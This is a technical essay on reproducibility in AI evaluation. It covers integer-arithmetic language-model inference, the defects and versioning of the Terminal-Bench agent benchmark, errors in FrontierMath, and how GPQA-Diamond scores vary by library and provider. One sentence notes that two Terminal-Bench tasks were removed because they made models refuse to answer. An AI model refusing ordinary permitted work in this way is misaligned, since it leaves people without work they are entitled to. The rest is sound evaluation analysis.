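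The operator of the server also has to turn the mode on. Someone who tests a model through a provider usually can't do this, or even find out the batch size. Researchers who run a model themselves can use a deterministic mode today. But to get the same tokens in five years, they would have to keep the old software and a GPU of the same type, much as arXiv keeps every TeX installation it has used.

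## Language models run in exact integer arithmetic

A TeX document gets the same line breaks on almost any computer because TeX chooses them using only integers. A few programmers have now rebuilt language models in the same way. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes Karim's program tritify, which uses no floating-point numbers while a model is running.

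Engineers had already used integer arithmetic in other fields where two computers have to get the same result. A video file stores most frames as corrections to earlier ones, so a small difference between the sender's arithmetic and the viewer's can build up from frame to frame. Older standards such as MPEG-2 let decoders round slightly differently. H.264, published in 2003, specified the main calculation in integers so that every decoder reconstructs the same picture.

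Some neural networks compress images by predicting how likely each value is and giving likely values shorter codes. The receiver needs exactly the same probabilities to decode the file, so one rounding difference can ruin the rest of the image. Ballé, Johnston and Minnen proposed integer networks as a solution in 2019. Two years later, I-BERT applied integer arithmetic to a whole transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, though mainly for speed.

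### From weights to integer codes

tritify converts a trained model once, before anyone uses it. In each table of weights, it finds the weight of greatest magnitude and divides the range from zero to that magnitude into 265,720 equal steps. Every weight becomes a whole number of steps, its code, and the table has one scale, the size of a step. If the largest weight is 0.8, a weight of 0.3 gets the code 99,645. TeX measures all lengths in the same unit, but here a table of small weights gets a small step, which avoids the loss of precision that small numbers suffer in TeX's format.

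The numbers a model computes as it runs, called activations, also become codes. tritify picks the scale for each table of activations while the model runs, based on the largest activation in that table.

To multiply two tables, tritify multiplies the codes and adds the products without rounding. The total must be rescaled before the next operation can use it, so tritify stores the conversion factor as an integer m divided by a power of two. It multiplies the total by m, divides by the power of two, and rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. Suppose the factor is 0.3, stored as 644,245,094 ÷ 2³¹, and the total is 1,005. The result is 301.4999998, which rounds to 301. With a factor of exactly 0.3, it would be 301.5, which rounds to 302. As with TeX's badness of 12, the result may be slightly off, but it is the same on every machine.

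Some steps need functions that integer arithmetic can't compute directly, such as the exponential in the softmax. tritify looks up their values in tables it builds in advance. For GELU, a smooth curve that some models apply to each activation, a table with a 20-bit index is off by at most 0.000048. Normalization needs a square root, which tritify calculates with an integer method.

### Why the order of addition stops mattering

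Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. tritify adds products of codes in 64-bit integers, which can hold the sum of over 100 million products, even if each is as large as possible. Sums in a language model usually have only thousands of terms.

The order of addition wouldn't matter even if a sum did overflow, provided that the numbers wrap around. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Adding 100 and 50 gives 150, which wraps to −106, and subtracting 60 gives −166, which wraps back to 90. Subtracting 60 before adding 50 also gives 90. Karim tested this on 200,000 random cases, some large enough to overflow.

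On overflow, some processors instead stop at the largest value they can store, so 100 + 50 gives 127, and subtracting 60 leaves 67 instead of 90. Chen (2026) points out in *The Integer Alibi* that the software library oneDNN adds pairs of 8-bit products this way, in 16 bits, on some x86 processors. A specification therefore has to define what happens on overflow or include a proof that it can't occur.

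Because tritify can do the additions in any order, it can use processor instructions that handle several numbers at once and divide the work among sixteen threads without changing any bit of the output.

### The same output on different machines

Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, on 512 tokens using two machines, an Apple M3 Max with an ARM processor and an AMD server with an x86 processor. The logits from both machines had the same SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that in practice changes if even one bit of the data does.

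A larger test used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 107 billion parameters. Each layer except the first contains 128 small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The model's codes take up 427 gigabytes, more than any of the three computers could hold in memory. The Apple machine ran everything except the experts, the AMD server held the first 75 experts of each layer, and a third machine held the other 53. When prompted for the capital of France, the three machines produced a seven-token answer in about ten and a half minutes. A single computer that read the experts from disk as needed produced the same tokens, and its fingerprints matched theirs after each of the 46 layers.

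In another test, Karim split a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B, across six machines in three places. Two of the machines were Raspberry Pis, and the output again matched that of a single machine.

All these results are for CPUs. Karim's evidence for GPUs is a single matrix multiplication, which gave the same bits on the Apple machine's CPU and GPU. No one has yet shown that tritify's results match on a GPU for a whole model.

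detllm, a program by Barry, covers more hardware but only one small model. According to Karim, it runs all of Qwen3-0.6B in integers and gets the same fingerprint on AMD, Intel and Apple CPUs and on two generations of Nvidia GPU. The developer's page for *Qwen3-4B-openbob-i8*, an integer version of a larger model, reports identical answers to six prompts on an AMD CPU and an Nvidia GPU, although the CPU test used an earlier release.

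Micic's *int-llm* is closer to a conformance test. It uses only integers to train a tiny model on a list of names, and the resulting file should match the published one byte for byte. The run takes about 2 seconds on a desktop computer and 10 minutes on the first Raspberry Pi. Anyone writing another integer implementation can use the published file as an exact reference, much as implementers of TeX use Knuth's TRIP output.

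### How far the integer model departs from the original

An integer model can repeat its own results exactly and still differ from the floating-point model it came from. On the 512-token test of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Karim found that the two versions' logits differed by up to 0.21. The versions still had the same most probable token at 509 of the 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. If no logit differs by more than 0.21, the top token can change only if its lead is 0.42 or less.

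Three flips in 512 tokens is about 0.6%. The sample is small, but the rate is about twice what Cooper and colleagues' figures suggest for moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU. At 0.6% per token, a 100-token answer would have a 44% chance of diverging from the original. A benchmark score from the integer version therefore measures a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

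In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built integer versions of three larger Qwen models and tested them on all 14,042 questions of MMLU and all 1,319 of GSM8K. The versions were built for a system that produces cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model. These proofs need an exact definition of the calculation, including how the program samples tokens and when it stops.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
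|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with the same most probable token as BF16 | 86.3% | 82.4% | 88.7% |
| MMLU, BF16 | 83.2% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| MMLU, integer version | 81.8% | 80.4% | 78.0% |
| GSM8K, BF16 | 88.6% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, integer version | 88.0% | 92.2% | 91.4% |

The first row comes from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. These models follow their originals less closely than tritify's does, probably mainly because their codes are much coarser. Solberg's weights, and the activations that enter most multiplications, range only from −127 to 127. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B, giving four more bits to two of the inputs to attention removed 37% of the loss in predicting text, but would also have made the proofs slower. Ordinary 8-bit versions of the same model, which still compute partly in floating point, lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU.

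Some changes were larger than the average suggests. On GSM8K, the BF16 version of Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and missed 31 that the integer version solved. Much of the difference came from a change in style. The integer version began 527 of its answers by thinking aloud ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the BF16 version. The integer version got 89.2% of these answers right, compared with 94.2% of its direct ones.

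Anyone who implements Solberg's definition correctly and uses the same questions, prompts and answer extraction should get exactly 81.8% on MMLU for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, with the same questions marked correct. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a second type of hardware. I-BERT also reports scores on a set of language tests, but they were meant to show that the conversion preserved accuracy, not that other machines would get the same scores.

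Knuth didn't have this problem because TeX's integer program was the original. When it computes a badness of 12 where the manual's formula gives 12.5, 12 is correct by definition. A language model's developer could likewise declare an integer version to be the official model. The developer would have to publish the codes and tables, not just the program that makes them, because Solberg's conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic and running it on another machine could change a code in rare cases.

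An integer model also needs limits, like TeX's maximum length of 16,384 points. Solberg's definition gives no result if certain intermediate numbers get too large. None did in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause failures. But Solberg had to add a special rule for very small activations. Without it, Qwen3-32B would have failed on any prompt that began with one of seven rare tokens.

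### Speed on CPUs and GPUs

tritify is slow. Its simplest version took 133.7 seconds to process the 512 tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the optimized version took 11.4 seconds, or about 45 tokens per second. In Thinking Machines' test of ordinary vLLM, one GPU generated about 3,800 tokens per second with a model sixteen times as large. The comparison is rough, because one program ran on a CPU and the other answered many requests at once on a GPU. It even favors tritify, since reading existing text is usually faster than generating new text. Karim makes no claim that tritify is faster than floating-point software.

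Integer arithmetic is not inherently slow. Solberg wrote a program that runs the integer Qwen2.5-32B on an Nvidia GPU and compared its speed with SGLang's, using 4,096-token prompts and 512-token answers. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Version | One request, tokens per second | 32 requests, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 27.5 | 213 |
| FP8 | 25.3 | 366 |
| BF16 | 21.0 | 196 |

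The figures for 32 requests include the time taken to read the prompts, while those for one request don't. BF16 did badly with 32 requests partly because its larger weights left too little memory to process all the requests together.

With one request, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so 8-bit weights help whether or not they are integers. With 32 requests, the integer version produced 42% fewer tokens than FP8, mostly because it was slow at processing prompts. Making floating-point results independent of batch size causes a similar slowdown. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% when SGLang runs in deterministic mode, which still doesn't make different types of GPU produce the same results.

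### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Karim writes that avoiding floating point is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for getting the same bits on every platform. That depends on whether the specification fixes the integer size, overflow behavior, rounding, and execution order.

tritify itself shows why integers are not sufficient. Because it sets the scale of the activations from the largest one in the table, other requests in the same batch can change the scale. With codes from −127 to 127 and a largest activation of 2, an activation of 0.3 gets the code 19, which stands for 0.299. If another request brings in an activation of 3, the same 0.3 gets the code 13, which stands for 0.307. Karim observed a related effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Processing the text all at once and processing it token by token gave different bits, although the most probable token never changed. The floating-point version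 gave identical bits both ways. detllm avoids the problem by choosing scales differently, and so does Solberg, who uses a separate scale for each token's activations.

Chen found that using integers for only part of the calculation can also fail. Many servers store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, add their products exactly, and then multiply the total by two floating-point scales. Chen ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on one GPU and changed only the kernel that does this. Each kernel reproduced its own results, but all 64 answers differed between the two kernels. The integer sums were identical, and the difference arose when the kernels applied the scales and rounded the result.

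In a follow-up, *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026), Chen rounded every scale to a power of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so the result needs no rounding and the order of the two multiplications doesn't matter. The kernels then gave identical answers to all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. The rest of the model still ran in floating point.

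A fully integer program can reproduce the same error on every machine. Normalization adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and OLMoE's settings file doesn't give its value. An early version of tritify assumed 0.000001 instead of the correct 0.00001. With the wrong value, it picked the same experts as the original model in only 45.5% of cases, compared with 99.2% (508 of 512) with the correct one. Karim's six-machine test used the wrong value, and its fingerprints still matched across the machines.

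Integers are not necessary either. ReproFuse came close with floating-point arithmetic and a fixed order of addition. Cankaya went further and wrote a CPU program that imitates the floating-point arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit. GPUs calculate exponentials with their own approximation, so Cankaya recorded the result for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. Most of the tests covered single layers of Qwen3-4B, but Cankaya also checked a full pass through the model.

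Solberg's GPU program uses floating-point circuits to do integer arithmetic. In the attention calculation, it stores small integers as FP16 numbers and adds their products in FP32. FP32 represents every integer up to 2²⁴ exactly, and Solberg's definition keeps the partial sums below that limit, so no rounding occurs.

TeX also supports Karim's remark. Its calculations used integers from the start, but Knuth still had to avoid dividing negative numbers because computers could round the results differently. The new integer models also differ in how they round, with −2.5 becoming −3 under tritify's rule and −2 under Solberg's. Either rule works if every implementation of the same model follows it.

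Integers were the only practical choice for TeX in 1982, because floating point had no finished standard. A programmer today can also use floating-point operations that IEEE 754 defines to the last bit, and so keep a model's original weights. But the fast matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs don't follow that standard for floating-point numbers, while their 8-bit integer instructions add products exactly. Integers therefore still have an advantage for a model that has to run quickly on several kinds of hardware.

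## Terminal-Bench, a benchmark revised instead of frozen

Exact arithmetic can make a model repeat its answers, but its score also depends on the test, which can contain mistakes or change over time. Knuth protected TeX by refusing to develop it further. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, keep revising it, and released five versions between November 2025 and November 2026.

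An agent is a language model that can use tools, in this case a computer's command line. It types a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, passes the commands and outputs between the model and the computer. A Terminal-Bench score therefore measures the model and the agent program together.

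### What a task consists of

Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks inspired by real work (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam. The agent gets a written instruction and a container, a sealed-off computer environment with the necessary files and programs installed. It works there until it finishes or runs out of time. Tests then check the result and mark the attempt as passed or failed. Each task also has limits on processors, memory and time, and a reference solution that should always pass.

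One task is called `overfull-hbox`, after the warning that TeX gives when a line is too wide.

A GSM8K question is a few lines of text with a numerical answer, and someone can check it in a minute. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, according to the project's *Continuous Benchmarks*. The task also relies on an operating system, software packages and often websites that its author doesn't control.

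### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Before releasing version 2.0, its developers had people and language models review the tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within months, the issue trackers still held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. A report doesn't prove that a task is faulty, and some of the proposed fixes only hid a symptom. Buchanan and colleagues therefore set up a procedure for auditing each task:

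1. An AI agent collects the evidence, including the task's files, logs of earlier attempts and users' complaints.
2. A second agent decides whether the task is defective, names the type of defect and drafts a repair.
3. A third agent challenges that verdict, rebuilds the container and runs the reference solution.
4. A human maintainer accepts or rejects the repair. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves.

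Two auditing agents, one using a Claude model and the other a GPT model, mostly agreed on which tasks were defective and why. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 20 of the 35 tasks that the procedure flagged (57.1%) were on the final list of repairs. That list contained 28 tasks, so the procedure caught 71.4% of them. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the procedure had helped to produce the list.

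The repaired benchmark is version 2.1, released in May 2026. In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed after the earlier version's release, which Buchanan and colleagues call *drift*. In 8, the resource limits were too tight. Some tasks had more than one defect. The table shows how often agents passed a few of the tasks before and after the repair.

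| Task | Defect in version 2.0 | Passed in 2.0 | Passed in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Instruction and tests disagree | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | Instruction and tests disagree | 0% | 53.3% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | Instruction and tests disagree, tight resources | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `crack-7z-hash` | Tight resources | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| `mteb-retrieve` | Instruction and tests disagree, drift | 15.0% | 41.7% |
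| `overfull-hbox` | Drift | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The largest gains came from tasks like the first three, where the tests had often rejected valid solutions. Smaller changes are harder to attribute to the revisions. For four tasks not shown here, the maintainers changed only the reference solution, which agents never see, and pass rates still moved by up to 7 points, probably because an agent's results vary from run to run.

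When a task's instruction and test disagree, either one can be changed to fix the problem. The Chinese company Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark, in which it usually changed the instruction to state what the test checks. Version 2.1 more often changes the test to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer this because a more explicit instruction can give away part of the solution. Knuth made a similar choice in 2021, when he corrected TeX's program in one case and its manual in another. In a benchmark, this choice affects a task's difficulty, so two careful fixes to the same task can lead to different scores.

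### Drift in a pinned environment

The developers had tried to prevent drift by using fixed, prebuilt container images in version 2.0, so everyone started with the same installed software (Terminal-Bench 2026, announcement of version 2.1). But the tasks could still reach the internet, where packages, public services and web pages kept changing. The announcement reports nine affected tasks, while the later paper reports twelve.

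A faulty build of the `overfull-hbox` environment left the tests without the correct data to compare with, so they accepted answers they should have rejected. Someone who ran the task after the build broke could get a higher score than someone who ran it before, although both used version 2.0. Freezing the 89 tasks would not have kept the benchmark from changing, just as leaving a LaTeX file alone doesn't stop other people from updating the packages it uses.

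Drift is also hard to see in a task's own files. When cheaper AI models audited the tasks, their agreement on which ones had drifted was only 0.21 to 0.41. Rebuilding the container and rerunning the reference solution was more reliable. Like Knuth's TRIP, this is a conformance test, but maintainers have to keep repeating it. It only detects drift that makes the reference solution fail, so it misses a new package version that makes a task easier if the reference solution still passes.

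To repair drift, the maintainers removed outside dependencies where they could and pinned the versions of the rest. A benchmark that ran entirely offline would drift much less. But Buchanan and colleagues point out that freezing the environment makes it less realistic, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 kept internet access because agents normally have it in their work.

### How the scores changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and an agent program, on both versions, and most scored higher on 2.1. On the best-fit line, a score of 60% on version 2.0 corresponds to about 64.5% on 2.1. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places in the ranking.

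The order of the agents stayed similar. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958. Its formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each one moved. With 19 agents, a value of 0.958 means that the squares of the moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. The correlation is high partly because the list runs from weak agents to strong ones, and no repair could lift the weakest over the strongest. It is less reassuring for someone choosing between two neighbors.

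The defects lowered some agents' scores more than others'. The two weakest agents scored lower on version 2.1 than on version 2.0. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when a test stops rejecting correct solutions. If the maintainers had not revised version 2.0, its scores would therefore have understated the progress of the best agents in particular.

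### A memory limit with no margin

Resource budgets affected scores even on tasks with no other defect. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores on version 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

A server has separate settings for how much memory it reserves for a container and the limit at which it stops the container. Version 2.0 recommended a single figure for each task, and Anthropic's system used that figure for both settings. Suppose the figure is 4 gigabytes and a correct solution normally needs 3.8. If two of its processes peak together, memory use may briefly reach 4.1, and the server ends the attempt. In the next run, the processes peak at different times and the same solution passes.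 The official leaderboard ran on a system that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

Fixing one exact number here put many runs close to a threshold, where small variations in timing decided the outcome, although it would normally make an experiment easier to repeat. Knuth solved the same kind of problem in TeX by adding an extra 10 sp for rows of dots, which moves the common case away from the threshold.

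Anthropic ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit at all. The model, the agent program and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results that Anthropic gives for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
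| Up to 3 times as much | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

When containers were given up to three times the specified resources, they crashed less often, but the score hardly changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on their way to a correct solution anyway. The result doesn't rule out a small effect, because scores at these settings still varied by almost 2 points, about as much as ordinary statistical noise.

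Beyond that level, the extra resources helped agents solve more tasks. Between three times and unlimited resources, errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would still be unexplained. In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for instance, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models work out the mathematics with Python's built-in tools and succeed under either limit. A tight limit favors agents that use few resources, while a generous one also rewards those that use heavy tools, and both abilities are reasonable to measure.

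The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real open-source software. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the normal memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The post gives no significance test for this difference, though scores rose steadily with memory.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For version 2.0, a limit of three times the specified resources would meet this condition. Anthropic also advises skepticism about leads below 3 points on such leaderboards unless the setups are known to match. This advice seems reasonable, but the experiments mainly used Anthropic's own models, and the company had not rigorously tested whether other models respond the same way.

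Time limits can matter even more than memory. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of version 2.1, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's standard agent program. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage in the original scores came mostly from making the model faster, not more capable.

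### Rerun, regrade or reuse

After version 2.1, the maintainers decided to keep revising the benchmark regularly. Their main difficulty was the cost of repeating every test after each correction. They adapted version numbering from software development, in which the position of the number that changes shows how large the revision is. They explained the rules when they released Terminal-Bench 4.0 in August 2026.

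| Number that goes up | What has changed | What happens to earlier attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | Something that affects the agent's work | Rerun | The time limit on every task becomes 8 hours |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | Only the tests | Regrade | A test no longer rejects a correct solution |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Nothing that should affect a score | Reuse | Someone corrects the documentation |

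The rules apply to each task separately, and the benchmark's version number reflects the largest change to any task. If one task has a new instruction and another has a new test, the maintainers rerun the first, regrade the second and keep the results of all the others.

Since version 3.0, the tests have run in their own container, which makes regrading possible. When an agent finishes, the system saves the files it produced and copies them into the test container. If the maintainers later correct a test, they can apply it to the saved files without paying to run the agent again. Verma similarly rescored one set of GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Regrading also works for a model that nobody can rerun because its provider has withdrawn it.

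Version 4.0 needed a new first number because it changed the resources and removed eight of the 74 tasks. Two had become too easy, two made models refuse to answer, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. Removing tasks can change a score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that solved 25 of the 74 tasks scored 33.8%. Removing only the two easy tasks, both of which it had solved, would lower its score to 23 out of 72, or 31.9%.

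By the same rules, version 2.1 should have been called 3.0, because it changed instructions and resource budgets. A reader who assumed that scores were comparable because the version number only rose from 2.0 to 2.1 would have been wrong by up to 12 points.

The latest version is 4.1, which Snorkel AI, a company that contributes tasks, described on 9 November 2026. It keeps the same 66 tasks and corrects their tests, so it is numbered to show that users only need to regrade earlier attempts. It also adds a separate set of 63 tasks that don't need a graphics processor.

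TeX's version numbers approach π, and Knuth intends every release since 1990 to be a case of reuse in Terminal-Bench's terms, so that nobody has to typeset an old document again. Terminal-Bench's first version number can instead grow forever, and each increase means that at least some old results no longer count.

One rule looks too generous. It lets maintainers reuse earlier attempts after fixing the version of a changing package, on the assumption that this doesn't affect scores. That assumption may be wrong if the package has already changed in a way that matters, because earlier attempts may have run under different conditions. The maintainers would then have to find out which ones to repeat.

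### A frozen mistake and a broken series

The argument for leaving a faulty benchmark alone is that old and new scores stay comparable. This argument is weaker for Terminal-Bench than for a list of questions, because drift can make scores incomparable even if nobody revises the benchmark. It applies more clearly to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, because the problems have definite answers and their text doesn't depend on any website.

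In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The share was higher after people checked the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the second version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

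In the first version, the error rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. A mathematician who made no mistakes would therefore have scored about 57% on the easier tiers, and a model could only have scored higher by giving wrong answers that matched the key. If that version had been frozen, scores would have stayed comparable, but improving models would have seemed to reach the limit of their ability when errors in the test were limiting their scores.

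Epoch AI still uses the old scores in an index that combines many benchmarks, but rescales them so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. A score of 40% on the easier tiers becomes 40 ÷ 57, or about 70%. This assumes that models got no credit on the faulty problems and would have done as well on corrected versions as on the sound problems. The second assumption is doubtful, since harder problems may contain more mistakes. When a model has taken both versions of the benchmark, the index uses only the newer score.

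Correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Terminal-Bench's repairs had much the same effect. Leaving errors in a frozen benchmark may therefore do little harm to someone who only wants to know which model is best. It does much more harm when the score itself matters, for instance to a company estimating what share of such tasks an agent can complete.

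Knuth could declare that TeX's last bugs will become features because a TeX document has no correct appearance apart from the one TeX gives it. A mathematics problem, however, has a right answer even if the answer key is wrong. Knuth also waited to freeze TeX until people had used it for years and few errors were left. Users and auditors found defects in almost a third of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks in six months, so freezing it at that point would have preserved far more mistakes than freezing TeX did.

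Repairing a benchmark also has drawbacks. Rerunning 19 agents takes money and access to the models, and if a trend line combines scores from different versions, readers can mistake the effect of a corrected test for progress. Freezing each version at release and putting later corrections into a new one helps. Epoch keeps the first version of FrontierMath available, and Terminal-Bench has a separate leaderboard for each version. Harbor, the platform that distributes Terminal-Bench, asks developers to cite the exact version with a score. Knuth requires a changed program to have a new name, but Terminal-Bench keeps its name across versions, so a developer who reports "72% on Terminal-Bench" hasn't specified which version was used.

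### After every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Terminal-Bench's maintainers call a task saturated if all the latest models, including the smaller ones in each family, solve it in all five attempts.

Version 2.1 was close to that point within four months. In September 2026, the top five entries on Harbor's leaderboard scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, with margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, so their order meant little. The harder tasks in version 3.0 spread the models out again. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 (83.8% and 78.9%) and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0 (33.8% and 21.1%). By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed version 2.1 among its "Legacy Evaluations" and used version 4.0 instead.

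An old frozen version is still useful for comparing weaker models, since the scores on that September leaderboard went down to 58.6%. It can also connect present models with past ones. Epoch's index covers 59 benchmarks, including GSM8K and the first version of FrontierMath. If some models have been run on both an old test and a new one, their results link the two scales, but only if nobody has changed the old test in the meantime.

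Saturated tasks could also serve as a conformance test. If a model normally solves a task five times out of five and suddenly fails it on a new server, the cause is more likely to be the server or the agent program than the model. A task that distinguishes well between models is much less useful for this, because some failures on it are normal.

Frozen public benchmarks have another weakness that TeX lacks. Their solutions spread across the internet and enter the training data of new models, which can then score well without being more capable. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) gave this and faulty tests as the two reasons OpenAI was abandoning a checked selection of SWE-bench problems that it had published only eighteen months earlier.

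A benchmark made of unsolved problems can be frozen without an answer key that can be wrong or leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. All models get the same problems and a budget of $300 for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The Lean translation of a conjecture could still be wrong. Once a proof is public, later models can learn it, so even this fixed list will gradually lose its value as a test.

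## GPQA-Diamond through different libraries and providers

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Everyone who runs it uses the same questions and answer key, so the benchmark doesn't change over time the way Terminal-Bench does. Epoch AI, which tests new models independently of their developers, looked at why GPQA-Diamond scores still depend on who runs the test. Some reasons lie in the software used to run it, and others in the company that serves the model.

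### Four versions of the prompt

GPQA's creators published code for running the test, but evaluators rarely use it now. They mostly use libraries that run many benchmarks in a common format, and each library has its own prompt. The table compares four of these libraries. A system message is text the model receives before the question.

| Library | Instruction with the question | System message | Default temperature |
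|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The first library uses greedy decoding by default when it tests a model through an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a provider). The other three use sampling, so two runs can differ even on a deterministic server. In simple-evals, OpenAI's older models get the "helpful assistant" message, two Claude models get a long set of instructions, and reasoning models get no system message.

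Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This gap of about 12 questions was not statistically significant on such a short test, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. These results don't rule out a real effect of two or three points.

Answer format used to affect scores more. In Epoch's own runs, an answer gets no credit unless it is written as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% and open-mistral-7b scored 13%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. Those scores mostly reflect how often the models failed to use the required format.

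Developers' published scores usually agree with independent ones. Epoch compared the two for eight leading models, one from each developer, and the largest gap was 2.8 points (69.8% against 67.0% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick). None of the gaps was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could not have detected gaps smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points.

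The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch suspects the settings differed, but such gaps are hard to trace because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

### The same weights from different providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a comparison service they run, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices varied less than speed, the length of text a provider accepts, and how it reports errors.

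Epoch ran GPQA-Diamond on five open-weight models through various providers and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score depended on the provider, and Epoch found several kinds of fault.

Some providers returned answers that were empty or stopped before reaching the length limit in the request. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test, so Epoch dropped the providers that couldn't supply them. A cut-off answer usually counts as wrong, as in Verma's test with a limit of 8 tokens.

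Some requests got no answer because the provider refused to handle so many in a short time, which is called a rate-limit error. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as wrong if it still failed. If 5% of requests fail this way, a model that would have scored 80% gets 76%. Epoch used this rule to measure the providers, but for its published scores it normally repeats failed requests until none are left. Two evaluators who use the same provider can therefore get different scores just by treating errors differently.

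The least visible fault involved reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. When Epoch sent requests to gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, the setting never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. Epoch could see this only because it had tested all three levels.

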